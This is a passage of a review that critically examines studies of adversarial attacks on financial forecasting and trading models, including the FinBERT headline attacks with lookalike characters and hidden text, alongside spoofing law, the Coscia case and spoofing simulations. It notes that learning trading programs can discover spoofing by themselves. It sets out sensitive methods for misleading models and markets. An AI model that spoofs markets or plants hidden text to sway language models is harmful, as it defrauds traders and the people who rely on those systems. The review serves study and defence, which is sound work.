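### A convolutional network on Google's daily prices

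In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (2022), Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues trained a one-dimensional convolutional network on Google's daily stock prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on prices up to 2018. Its input is a 30-day window of price changes in dollars. Two convolutional layers, with filters three days long, and two fully connected layers turn the window into a "buy" or "sell" signal with a 14-day horizon.

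The gradient sign attack changes each of the 30 entries by ε. The researchers raised ε from zero to $4.54, the average size of a daily price change, in ten equal steps. As ε increased, accuracy, precision and recall dropped sharply, the loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72, and the profit in a trading simulation fell.

The limit is meant to keep a person from noticing an abnormal price movement, but it still allows large changes. At the largest ε, the attack can cancel a typical day's rise or double it. The changes add up because the inputs are price differences. If the attack raised all 30 differences by $4.54, the price at the end of the window would be $136 too high.

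The single-value attack changes only one of the 30 daily price differences in each window, by up to $10.42, or two standard deviations of those differences. It tries each difference in turn and keeps the change that produces the highest loss. The attack reduced profit and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal classes, by about half as much as the gradient sign attack did. Its total change was only about a thirteenth as large, which suggests that the model's output depended heavily on a few days in each window. The change to the underlying prices is larger than this implies, however, because altering only one difference means moving every later price by the same amount. A single false price would instead alter two successive differences in opposite directions.

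A model that always answered "50 percent" would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss of 4.95 on unaltered data is an average per forecast, as is usual, the model was often confidently wrong before the attack. An attack can then raise the loss further by making wrong forecasts more confident, without changing any trade. When Gallagher and colleagues retrained the network for an experiment on label flipping, an attack on the training data, the loss on unaltered data was 2.65. The same design can evidently produce quite different models, and the results for altered prices come from one model and one stock.

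The fall in accuracy and profit is more meaningful, but it depends on hindsight because both attacks, like Goldblum's first, need the correct label, which here depends on a price two weeks in the future. An attacker who didn't know that price would sometimes push the program toward "sell" and prevent a bad purchase.

An earlier study, Mode and Hoque's *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020), attacked forecasts of the price itself. It compared a convolutional network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM), which used 60 days of Google prices and volumes to predict the next day's opening price. The table gives the percentage increase in root mean squared error. The last two columns show the increase when a perturbation computed on one model is applied to the other two.

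| Model | One-step sign attack | Iterated attack | Iterated attack computed on the convolutional network | Iterated attack computed on the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 16.0 | 35.2 | (same model) | 18.6 |
| LSTM | 12.9 | 27.2 | 24.1 | (same model) |
| Gated recurrent unit | 13.1 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.4 |

The iterated perturbations computed on the convolutional network raised the other two models' errors. These increases were more than 80% as large as those caused by perturbations computed on those models themselves. But all three models used the same data and inputs, as in the transfer tests by Goldblum and Nehemya.

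Mode and Hoque allowed changes of up to 0.2 to normalised inputs, a very loose bound given that the normalised price stayed between 0.45 and 0.9 during the test period. In one of their examples, the iterated attack moved the convolutional network's forecast from 0.781 to 0.975, a change of 0.194. A trivial model that predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's would have changed its forecast by the full 0.2 if the attacker had changed today's price by that amount. The experiment confirms that false prices lead to false forecasts, but it gives little evidence that neural networks are especially vulnerable.

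### Prices drawn as images

Some models convert prices into images for convolutional networks designed to process them. One approach uses candlestick charts, which show the opening, highest, lowest and closing price of each period as a single bar. Traders look for named patterns in these bars, such as the "morning star", which they read as a sign that a fall in prices is ending.

Chen, Shur and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner*, wrote rules for eight such patterns and labelled 1,500 ten-bar examples of each in one-minute euro–dollar exchange rates from 2010 to 2018. The preprocessing scales the prices to values x between 0 and 1, converts each x to an angle φ = arccos x, and fills a ten-by-ten table with the numbers cos(φᵢ + φⱼ). The diagonal entries equal 2x² − 1, so the scaled prices can be recovered from them.

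This allows an attack to alter the picture and still produce an actual series of prices. The attack multiplies the diagonal entries by random factors, recovers the prices, recomputes the whole table from them and checks whether the network's output has changed. An earlier paper, *Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020), used factors between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, a price 80 percent of the way up the window's range has a diagonal entry of 0.28, and raising that entry by 20 percent moves the price to about 82 percent. The attack succeeded on 64 percent of examples with up to ten successive rounds of these changes.

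For the 2020 defense, the researchers altered examples using factors drawn between 0.99 and 1.01, kept those that the network still labelled correctly, and retrained it on an equal mix of these and the originals. Its accuracy averaged 90.85 percent over 100 training runs, compared with 90.72 percent when it was trained on the originals alone. The attack's success rate fell from 70.88 to 62.64 percent overall, but the change varied by pattern, with a fall from 48 to 26 percent for one and a rise from 93.9 to 94.7 percent for another.

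Even after this training, the attack succeeded more than half the time. The improvement is uncertain because Chen and colleagues attacked only the most accurate model from each set of 100, and two models can differ by chance alone. Some of the attack's successes may not be errors. As the researchers point out, turning a rising bar into a falling one destroys the pattern, so a network that then changes its answer may be right. Both papers test whether a network recognizes patterns by their definitions, so neither shows how a wrong answer would affect a price forecast or a trade.

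Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, applied image attacks to forecasts of whether the Shanghai gold price would rise or fall the next day, using data from 2005 to 2025. For each window of 15 trading days, Ma made one image of prices and volumes and another of 15 technical indicators, such as measures of trend. Because the direction of a tiny price move is mostly noise, the tests exclude cases where the next day's move was smaller than a chosen threshold. A live program could not exclude these cases, because the next day's price would not be available yet.

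The limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel ranged from a quarter of a gray level to one full level, out of 255. Even within these limits, models with ordinary training lost much of their accuracy, and the loss depended on which picture the attacker changed. Ma compared two ways of combining the pictures. Early fusion stacks them into one input, while late fusion gives each its own network and combines the outputs. Late fusion often reduced the damage when the attacker changed only one picture, but attacks on both remained hard to withstand. Penalizing disagreement between the two networks during training made them agree more but did not reliably make them more robust.

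The bounds can be this small because the two pictures together have 131,072 pixels, and small effects from each can add up. Changes this small have the same problem as price changes smaller than a tick, because an ordinary image file stores whole gray levels and rounding would remove a change of a quarter level. Ma describes the tests as a stress test for the chosen pictures, not as a model of a real financial attacker.

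Late fusion helped when the attack altered only one of the two pictures, but that is the least likely result of falsifying prices. A program draws both pictures from the same 15 days of data, so a false price would normally alter both. To alter only one, the attacker would have to get into the program after it had drawn them.

### Changing the slope of a forecast

Most of these attacks are designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible, but a trader may care more about its direction than its average error. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, therefore designed an attack on the forecast's slope. The target is N-HiTS, a forecasting network that combines predictions made at several time scales. Luszczynski trained it on daily prices from 2015 to 2025 for 360 S&P 500 stocks. The model takes 100 days of prices, and averages and other features computed from them, and predicts the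 next 20 days.

One version of the attack measures the slope m between the two endpoints of the forecast, and another uses the slope of the line of best fit. Both minimize the same loss:

loss = c · e^(−t·d·m)

Here t is 1 to push the forecast up and −1 to push it down, and c and d are constants. With t = c = d = 1, the loss is 1 for a flat forecast, 0.37 for a slope of 1 and 2.72 for a slope of −1. To flatten the forecast, the attack uses the loss c·m² instead. The attack lowers the loss by applying the iterated sign method to the daily prices. No price may move by more than a fixed percentage of the stock's median price.

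Minimizing −t·m instead of the exponential would give the same perturbation, because the algorithm uses only the sign of each gradient component. For positive c and d, that sign depends only on whether a higher price on that day would raise or lower the slope.

The attacks covered the first 300 days of each of 72 test stocks. With a bound of 2 percent, the averages were as follows:

| Attack | Mean absolute error ($) | Endpoint slope ($ per day) | Slope of best fit ($ per day) |
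|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| Iterated sign attack on the error | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| Endpoint slope, up | 2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| Endpoint slope, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.0175 |
| Best fit, up | 2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |
| Best fit, down | 2.71 | 0.0156 | −0.0050 |

The endpoint attack doubled the slope but raised the average error by only 11 cents, or 5 percent. The ordinary attack raised the error by 57 percent and left the slope almost unchanged. Someone who monitored only the average error would have judged the ordinary attack far more dangerous. A network trained to detect the slope attacks did little better than chance.

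The endpoint attack has so little effect on the error because it needs to change only the forecasts at the two ends. Over the roughly 200 days the slope covers, the average forecast rise went from about $6.70 to $13.50. Lowering the first ten daily forecasts by $3.40 and raising the last ten by the same amount would produce the whole increase in slope, but would change the forecasts by an average of only 34 cents.

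The upward attack added 0.0339 to the average slope and the downward attack subtracted the same amount. The upward attack doubled the slope only because this shift happened to match the original average. A bound of 0.5 percent raised the endpoint slope to 0.0437 and a bound of 4 percent raised it to 0.0893, so each further increase in the bound had a smaller effect.

The attack meant to flatten the forecasts left an average endpoint slope of 0.0180, while the downward attack brought it almost to zero. The symmetry probably helps to explain this too, because the flattening attack lowers rising forecasts and raises falling ones, so part of its effect cancels in the average. Luszczynski suggests instead that the squared loss is too weak compared with the exponential loss, but an algorithm that uses only the signs of the gradient is not affected by the strength of the loss.

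The study joins many successive 20-day N-HiTS forecasts into one line, averaging them where they overlap, so the two endpoints of the 200-day slope come from forecasts made months apart. A trader would not see this slope on any given day. The study did not simulate any trades, and a program that bought when a single 20-day forecast sloped upward might react much less, or much more, than these figures suggest. The attack uses one altered price series for all the overlapping windows, which avoids the inconsistency that Su and colleagues found in other methods. But it requires the model's parameters, and it adjusts early prices using later ones, which nobody knows in a live market.

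### Pretrained forecasting models

N-HiTS learned from stock prices alone. Time-series foundation models instead learn from data in many fields, and users then apply them to new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six of them with a bound that limits both the number of altered values and the size of each change:

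‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker may alter a share r of the L values in the input, so with L = 128 and r = 0.25 the attacker may change 32 values. By default these are the most recent ones, because the researchers found that the values closest to the forecast usually had the largest gradients.

To compare different series, they limit the change to ε times the variance of the input. Unless the series has already been standardized, this limit depends on the unit of measurement. If a price has a standard deviation of $2, its variance is 4 and ε = 0.5 allows a change of $2. For the same price in cents, the variance is 40,000 and the limit is 20,000 cents, or $200. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation instead would have avoided this problem.

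Averaged over a range of bounds, a gradient attack raised the error of one model, TimesFM, by 15 to 49 times its original value, depending on the dataset. It raised the error of three others, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai, by 4 to 163 percent. The researchers did not run this attack on the remaining two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, because they convert their inputs into discrete steps, which limits the use of gradients.

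TimeMoE is less robust than the gradient attack suggests. That attack raised its error by 31 percent on average over the eight datasets. An attack that only queried the model and kept the changes that worked raised it by 77 percent, and did more damage on every dataset. Goldblum's LSTM showed the same sign of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the masking in TimeMoE comes from the gates that direct each input to different parts of the network.

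A longer input made the forecasts more accurate but easier to attack. When the attacker could alter half of the values, extending the input from 128 to 512 steps increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. The longer input also gave the attacker 256 values to change instead of 64, so the model's longer memory only partly explains the increase.

The eight datasets cover traffic, electricity, computer systems, weather, solar power, sales and births, but not financial prices. Most of these series follow daily, weekly or yearly cycles that a model can learn. An unattacked forecast of such a series can have a very small error, so even a moderate disturbance can be many times larger than that error. Forecasts of stock prices start with larger errors, so the same disturbance would probably increase the error by a smaller percentage, though it could still change a trade.

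### One false price in a two-year simulation

*The Ephemeral Threat* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2025) studies how one false price affects a complete trading system. The paper calls the change an ephemeral perturbation because it affects one stock on one day. The attacker intercepts the data between the broker and the trading program but cannot see the model, its parameters or the trading rules. The false price should look like an ordinary transmission error, since an obvious fault might lead the system's owners to change brokers.

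The system uses LSTM networks to predict the next day's prices of 38 stocks and trades on the predictions. *SAMLAF*, Apruzzese and Rizvani's summary of the project, reports that the system increased its starting capital by 25 percent in a 666-day simulation without an attack. The researchers then repeated the simulation, introducing perturbations of different sizes on each day in turn. More than 60 percent of the perturbations lowered the final return. In the example they describe, the LSTM's predictions hardly changed, and the system made a smaller profit.

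A trading rule with a threshold can turn a negligible change in a forecast into a different decision. In the researchers' later version of the system, the trading signal is the predicted price change as a share of the current price:

signal = (predicted price − current price) / current price

Suppose the program buys when the signal exceeds 1 percent. A stock stands at $100.00 and the model predicts $100.98, so the signal is 0.98 percent and the program does nothing. If the attacker reports a price of $99.95 and the prediction falls by one cent to $100.97, the signal becomes 1.02 percent and the program buys. The false price affects the signal mainly by lowering the price from which the predicted gain is measured, so the program would have bought even if the prediction had stayed at $100.98.

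A false price has lasting effects because the program has limited cash. Suppose the false price leads it to spend its entire $10,000 on one stock, so it can't buy a second stock that it would have bought the next day. The first stock gains 2 percent and the second 8 percent before the program would sell either, so the account holds $10,200 instead of $10,800. If every later trade earned the same percentage as it would have without the false price, the account would stay 5.6 percent behind. In practice, the later trades may also change, because the program has different amounts of cash on different days and sells different stocks to raise more.

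If the first stock had gained 8 percent and the second 2 percent, the false price would have made the owners richer. Apruzzese and Rizvani acknowledge that a wrong decision can lead to a higher profit later. An attacker who does not know the future or the model cannot tell in advance whether the false price will cause a loss or a gain. The victim's loss also does not go to the attacker, who would need some other way to profit from it.

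### Would random errors do the same?

The attacker in this study has no information to help it choose a harmful perturbation, so the perturbations are similar to random errors. A faulty connection that reported the same stock at $99.95 would trigger the same purchase. The experiment measures how sensitive the system is to bad data, but cannot show that a deliberate attacker does more harm than a fault.

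If a changed trade were equally likely to help or hurt, about half of the perturbations that affected the return would lower it, and a share above 60 percent looks clearly higher. The trials are far from independent, because they share the same price history and false prices on neighboring days can lead to the same changed purchase. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from 666 independent trials, where chance would produce a deviation of more than 4 percentage points from one half only about one time in twenty. Some perturbations may also have had no effect, in which case the harmful share of the rest would be higher than reported.

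A more important problem is that all the trials share the same baseline, a 25 percent return from one particular sequence of trades. Suppose that 1,000 nearly identical systems, differing only in tiny data errors, would have earned between 15 and 30 percent, and that the original system beat 650 of them. Then 65 percent of random errors would lower the return, though none would be harmful in any general sense. Such a lucky baseline is quite likely, because researchers need a profitable system before they can show that an attack reduces its profit.

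The same group's next study, *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026), provides some evidence on this question and also measures the losses. It added FinBERT, a language model that scores news headlines as good or bad for a stock. The new system traded ten large US stocks with $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025 and earned 19.2 percent without an attack, compared with 7.9 percent using price forecasts alone.

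The attacks altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in ways invisible to a human reader. One attack used lookalike characters so that the program no longer recognized the company's name and ignored the headline. The other added hidden text to make the news seem bad. The researchers ran the simulation again for every stock and every day with news:

| | Company name not recognized | Hidden negative text |
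|---|---|---|
| Average change in final return (points) | −3.67 | −3.18 |
| Worst result (points) | −17.7 | −17.7 |
| Worst case | Tesla, 28 February 2024 | Tesla, 28 February 2024 |

For the attack on company names, the average change was −3.67 points and the average absolute change was 4.46 points, so total losses were about ten times total gains. The best result for the victim was a gain of 4.58 points, from an attack on Nvidia headlines on 29 February, one day after the attack with the worst result. Both dates are close to the start of the simulation, when a changed trade has the most time to affect later ones. The two attacks work differently but produced the same loss for Tesla on the same day, probably because both led to the same changed trade.

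An average loss of 3.67 points is too large to be the value of the missing news. All the news for ten stocks over 14 months raised the return by 11.3 points, which is less than 0.003 points for each of the roughly 4,200 combinations of stock and day if spread evenly. News is worth much more on some days than on others, but an average day's headlines about one company seem very unlikely to account for about a third of the total gain.

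The discrepancy would make sense if the baseline return of 19.2 percent was lucky. If most slightly different sequences of trades earned around 15 or 16 percent, almost any disturbance would lower the return to about that level. Rizvani and colleagues also ran the system with nine other language models and no attack. Eight of the nine earned less than the FinBERT version, and the average for all nine was 16.6 percent. Changing the language model lowered the return by 2.6 points on average, not much less than an attack did. Some of that difference may come from worse headline scores, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

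A simple, direct test would be to run the unattacked system several hundred times with small random errors in its data and record the spread of final returns. If the attacked runs fell within that spread, the losses would come from a fragile trading rule and a lucky baseline. If their returns were clearly lower, the false prices or headlines would be harmful in themselves. The owners could also use the results to estimate how much of the original 25 or 19 percent return they could expect to earn again.

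## Spoofing and other manipulation by placing orders

Unlike a false price on a data feed, an order on the exchange can be filled, and every other participant can respond to it. Traders misled each other with orders before anyone computed adversarial perturbations, so lawmakers, courts and researchers have studied the practice outside the field of adversarial machine learning.

### Spoofing and layering

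Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) define layering as placing a relatively large number of orders on one side of the book to cause an unwarranted price change. In the example book, a trader who wants to sell 500 shares might post buy orders for 2,000 shares at each of $9.99, $9.98 and $9.97. If other traders take these as a sign of strong demand and raise their bids, the trader sells to them at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

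Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, prohibits spoofing on futures and swaps exchanges. The statute defines spoofing as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before execution. In its guidance, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013), which regulates these markets, declined to require that the trader also intend to manipulate prices. In a 2011 draft of that guidance, it took the view that reckless conduct is not spoofing but that a single instance of trading can be. One of the draft's examples, posting multiple orders to create a false appearance of depth, is close to layering. Stocks fall under securities law, which bans manipulation in more general terms.

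The definition does not mention size, so a one-share order can be a spoof if the trader intends to cancel it, and a million-share order is not a spoof if the trader wants it to trade.

### The Coscia case

In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia used two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, that placed a small order on one side of the book and large orders on the other. Coscia wanted only the small order to fill. The large orders pushed the market toward the small order's price, and the programs then did the same in the opposite direction to close the position at a profit. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the programs canceled the large orders after a brief time, when one of them partly filled, or when the small order filled completely.

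Coscia's scheme ran for about ten weeks, produced more than 450,000 large orders and earned about $1.4 million, according to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia*. That is roughly 9,000 large orders per trading day and $3 of profit per large order. The program cancelled the large orders within milliseconds.

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Honest traders also cancel orders, for example because the price has moved, so the case depended on what Coscia intended when he placed his. The law firm Davis Polk (2017) notes that the court inferred this intent partly from the design of his program, which was set to cancel large orders whenever they were at risk of being filled. The programmer also testified.

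### Which orders could move the market?

A regulator who sees only the order book can estimate whether a given order would have been profitable as a spoof, but cannot tell what the trader intended. Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet make such estimates for cryptocurrency exchanges in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They use data on individual orders, and their input variables summarize recent orders by size and distance from the best price.

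The variables come from Hawkes processes, models in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. An order counts fully when it arrives and then fades, at a different speed in each variable. After three seconds, an order for 10 coins counts as 1.25 in a variable with a half-life of one second and about 8.1 in one with a half-life of ten seconds.

From these variables, a neural network predicts a probability for each possible move of the mid-price. Comparing the prediction with and without an additional order gives the order's effect on the expected price, and from this Fabre and Challet compute the expected gain of a trader who placed it as a fake. In simplified form, for a trader who wants to sell q shares and posts a fake buy order for Q shares,

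expected gain = q × (rise in expected price) − Q × (chance of a fill) × (loss per filled share)

As an invented example, suppose a trader sells q = 1,000 shares, places a fake buy order for Q = 5,000 shares, and loses one cent on each fake-order share that fills. Close to the best price, the fake order might raise the expected sale price by 0.10 cents and have a 2 percent chance of filling. On average, the trader would gain $1.00 on the sale and lose $1.00 on fills, so the spoof earns nothing. Farther away, the order might raise the expected price by only 0.04 cents but have a 0.2 percent chance of filling. The average gain is then 40 cents and the average loss 10 cents, so the farther order earns more even though it moves the price less. Fabre and Challet find that models of spoofing that ignore an order's distance from the best price do not describe the data adequately.

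They then applied the method to submitted orders and found that 31 percent of the large ones could have spoofed the market. The data contain no labels of real spoofing, so nobody can calculate how many of these orders were spoofs or how often the method is right. If 1 percent of large orders were spoofs and the method flagged them all, 30 of every 31 flagged orders would still be genuine.

The figure also assumes that an order causes the price change the network predicts after it. A trader who posts a large genuine buy order often buys more afterwards, and that later buying may raise the price. The network would learn that such orders precede a rise. A spoofer who posts the same order but buys nothing afterwards would cause only the part of the rise that comes from other traders' reactions.

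The data description and the training both refer to December 2022, but the detection run is dated December 2024. If all the dates are correct, the network was trained on data two years older than the orders it assessed, and the market may have changed since. If one of the dates is a misprint, training and detection used data from the same month and may have overlapped. The 31 percent figure is best read as an estimate of opportunity in one market over a short period.

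### Gradient signs turned into one-lot orders

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) built orders from a gradient and let them trade in a simulated market. The market has 40 investors, half buying and half selling, and one market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell. The adversary cannot see the market maker's rule, so it uses a surrogate, a logistic regression that predicts the next market move from the prices and sizes at 20 levels on each side of the order book, with about 70 percent precision.

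Miot requires that the attacker be able to influence such a surrogate's inputs and that the surrogate predict something the targeted traders care about. Some changes indicated by the gradient still cannot be made by placing orders, so the adversary ignores the 40 signs for prices. For each of the 40 sizes, it places a one-lot order at that level, on the same side of the book if the sign is positive and on the opposite side if it is negative. It cancels all its orders at the next round.

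The bound ε does not apply to the trading experiment, because every order is one lot. On average, the book holds about 19 lots at the best price, 16 to 17 at each of the next ten levels, and between 4 and 10 at each of the farthest levels. Forty lots are roughly 7 percent of a full book.

A logistic regression bases its prediction on one weighted sum, so the gradient of its loss is always a multiple of the same weights. The gradient's signs can therefore form only two patterns, each the reverse of the other. Miot trained a separate classifier to predict the signs quickly, but the adversary in effect chooses between two fixed perturbations.

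The table gives the market maker's profit over a million trading rounds for each setup. The last two rows are percentages of the first.

| Setup | Mean | Median | First quartile | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 177,000 | 54,000 | 39,000 | 199,000 |
| Random one-lot orders | 71% | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Computed one-lot orders | 67% | 92% | 72% | 70% |

Orders computed from the gradient lowered the market maker's mean profit by 33 percent, but random orders lowered it by 29 percent. Most of the damage therefore came from adding another trader to the market, not from using the gradient to choose its orders. The adversary lost about 50,000 on average to reduce the market maker's profit by about 58,000, and the money went to the investors.

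The market maker was also an unusually easy target. It compares the total size of all buy and sell orders and moves its quotes by 10 percent toward the larger side, however small the difference. With a best bid of $10.00, it bids $10.45 if buy orders exceed sell orders by one lot and $8.55 if sell orders exceed buy orders by one lot. Miot concludes that adversarial trading can work in a concrete trading setup. In the simulation, attackers could turn gradient signs into real orders, but they did little better than with random orders and lost money.

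### An adversary trained against a trading program

An attacker that can learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, does not need a gradient. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, trained an adversary this way in ABIDES, a simulated exchange where other programs respond to each order. The three trading agents it attacked, also trained by reinforcement learning, were a simple baseline, an ensemble of three algorithms and a program from an industrial partner. All three read the ten best price levels on each side of the order book, along with their own holdings and three technical indicators.

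The adversary's network combines convolutional and fully connected layers. Its reward combines its own financial results with how much its orders change the probability of the victim's chosen action. It starts with the same budget as the victim and has no access to the victim's parameters or code. But it receives the victim's inputs, decisions and resulting profit at each step, so Ataiefard and Hemmati call the setting "gray-box". They argue that many platforms publish such decisions. On an exchange with anonymous orders, however, an attacker would have to guess which orders came from the victim.

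They ran more than 50 simulated trading days for each experiment. Averaged over three market configurations, the results were:

| Victim | Change in action probability | Victim's loss of returns | Adversary's loss | Victim's losses from direct trades with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7% | 87.9% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Ensemble | 28.7% | 74.5% | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| Industrial | 21.2% | 66.8% | 40.0% | 12.4% |

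The last column shows that the victims lost relatively little in trades with the adversary, so most of the damage came through changes to the market or to their decisions. The better programs were harder and more expensive to manipulate.

The size of the losses is less certain. For the baseline and the ensemble, the reward is the change in portfolio value at each step, so the rewards should add up to the return for the day. Both had a negative average reward under attack in every configuration, which implies that they lost more than 100 percent of their normal returns, but the reported losses are between 74 and 95 percent.

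Ataiefard and Hemmati also conclude that the attack cost the adversary less than the victim, but the two percentages may not be comparable. They describe the adversary's loss as a share of its starting budget and the victim's as a share of its returns. If both start with $100,000 and the industrial program would normally earn $2,000, the program loses $1,336 (66.8 percent of its returns) and the adversary loses $40,000 (40 percent of its budget).

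The study has no control in which a trader with the same budget places random orders. Miot's results suggest that random orders could cause much of the harm. A trader with a budget as large as the victim's can also move prices by ordinary buying, without misleading anyone's model.

### Traders who learn from the book

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated classic spoofing against traders who learn from recent orders, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, extended the model. Some of the simulated traders ignore the order book and rely on their own noisy estimate of the asset's value. The others also estimate the chance that an order at a given price will trade. For a buy order at price P, that chance is

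(T + A) / (T + A + R)

The trader estimates the probability that a buy order at price P will trade as (T + A) / (T + A + R). T is the number of recent buy orders at or below P that traded, A is the number of sell orders at or below P, and R is the number of buy orders at or above P that failed to trade. With T = 6, A = 2 and R = 4, the estimate is 8/12, or 67 percent. The trader then chooses the price with the highest expected profit.

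The spoofer keeps a buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid. Because this order never trades, it raises R for every price up to its own. If R rises from 4 to 8, the estimate drops to 50 percent, and buyers bid more to improve their chances. The traders count an order as a full failure only after it has waited for an average of 200 time steps, so a spoof withdrawn after 50 steps counts as a quarter of a failure.

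In markets with 28 traders, spoofing reduced the learning traders' surplus (their total gain from trading) by an average of 184, or about 1 percent of the most that all traders together could have gained. Traders who ignored the order book gained 19. With 65 traders, the learning traders lost 238 and those who ignored the book gained 40. The spoofer gained much less from spoofing than the learning traders lost. When it bought one unit, spoofed and then sold, its average profit in the smaller market was 206.1, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without spoofing.

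The traders could respond to spoofing by ignoring the order book. Wang and colleagues let them choose among eleven strategies and looked for Nash equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching. Spoofing made learning from the book less common, but in most markets some traders still did it because the information remained useful, so a spoofer would still have traders to deceive.

An exchange can also respond to spoofing by hiding the best price levels in its order book, which forces the spoofer to place visible orders farther from the market. Wang and colleagues simulated hiding one, two or four levels on each side and found that this greatly reduced the price distortion. Traders who learned from the book generally stayed competitive when one or two levels were hidden, but hiding four could make the book much less useful to honest traders.

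In another simulation, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in markets with high liquidity, where traders can buy and sell large amounts easily. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated ten fast traders among 1,000 slower ones, with the fast traders predicting prices from the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Larger spoof orders harmed the fast traders more, up to a limit, but it made no difference whether the orders were at a depth of 3 or 8. This seems to conflict with Fabre and Challet's finding about distance, probably because a trader who simply adds up the shares on each side gives a distant order as much weight as a near one.

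Spoofing these learning traders is similar to an adversarial perturbation, although none of them is a neural network. Wang and colleagues describe spoofing as an attack on a learned model, where the attack must respect the rules of the market.

### Computed orders compared with spoof orders

| Orders | Size | Lifetime | Fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia's large orders | Large compared with the orders meant to trade | Milliseconds | A partial fill triggered cancellation |
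| Spoofing simulated by Wang and colleagues | 200 units, when an average side of the book held 12 or 30 | Until the best bid changed | Impossible by assumption |
| Miot's computed orders | One lot per level, when levels held 4 to 19 | One trading round | Possible, with an average loss of about 50,000 |
| Goldblum's computed orders | Under 0.1 to 2.5 percent of the book | Up to one minute | Average cost below $1, with no market response |

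A classic spoof order has to be large enough to change other traders' view of demand. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, it was 7 to 17 times as large as one side of the average book. Computed orders can be far smaller because they exploit a particular model's weights or, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the layout of its input. A small order is also harder to notice and exposes its owner to less risk if it fills.

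The zero or near-zero costs in the table come from favorable assumptions. Wang's spoofer reacts instantly, and Goldblum's simulation has no other traders to respond. The adversary lost money in the two simulations where its orders could fill and other traders could respond, one by Miot and the other by Ataiefard and Hemmati. It might still profit from a position elsewhere, but neither study tested this.

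Most genuine orders, like spoofs, end in cancellation, and the median lifetime of a Nasdaq limit order is below one second, according to one study that Wang and colleagues cite. A short lifetime therefore does not identify a spoof. This helps attackers hide and makes the trader's intent legally decisive.

A trader who computes a perturbation, submits it as orders and plans to cancel them, as Miot's adversary does every round, is fairly clearly spoofing. One-share orders that the trader is willing to let fill might fall outside the definition of spoofing but still count as manipulation under broader rules. Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary may also fall outside the definition, since it moves the market by trading.

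Intent is even harder to establish if a program discovers spoofing by itself. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, shows in a model that a learning market maker spoofs more often the more risk it tolerates in its holdings. Goldblum's optimizer also arrived at spoof-like patterns without being told to imitate them. Nobody in either case wrote a rule like Coscia's, which the court could read as evidence of a plan.

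No documented case appears to have established that a spoofer targeted a neural network. The evidence against Coscia was that his large orders tricked other firms' algorithms, but an algorithm that only compares the number of shares on each side of the order book would also react to them. In its case against Navinder Sarao, a trader whom prosecutors linked to the 2010 Flash Crash, the CFTC noted that many market participants make this comparison, according to Wang and Wellman. Large fake orders would probably affect a neural network that has learned to make the same comparison, whether or not the spoofer knew about it.

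## Whether one fooled model can set off a chain of bad trades

A fooled trading program mostly costs its own owners money. The error becomes a problem for the whole market only if many programs make it at the same time, their orders move the price, and other programs then trade on that move. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that errors which would be acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of AI agents. For an adversarial perturbation, the chain has five links:

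| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The perturbation reaches many programs | Certain for an order on the exchange, which everyone can see; only inferred for a falsified feed |
| Their models err in the same direction | Measured on recorded data, for models with the same inputs |
| Their execution rules trade on the error | Simulated, for one account at a time |
| The trades move the price | Measured in real markets, for ordinary orders |
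| Other programs react to the move | Observed in real crashes and simulated, but not with fooled convolutional or recurrent networks |

No published study appears to have tested norm-bounded perturbations against convolutional or LSTM traders in a market that reacts to their orders. Miot's simulated market comes closest, but its target was a market maker with a fixed rule. The market also had two safeguards: its reference price could not change by more than 10 percent per round, and a trader whose losses passed a set limit had to stop trading. Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked neural networks in a market that reacts, but only one at a time, and they limited the adversary by its budget, not by a norm. Neither simulation contained a population of similar models through which an error could spread.

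The evidence that models err together is also incomplete, because Goldblum and Nehemya and colleagues tested transfer only between models with the same inputs.

### One hundred programs and twenty levels

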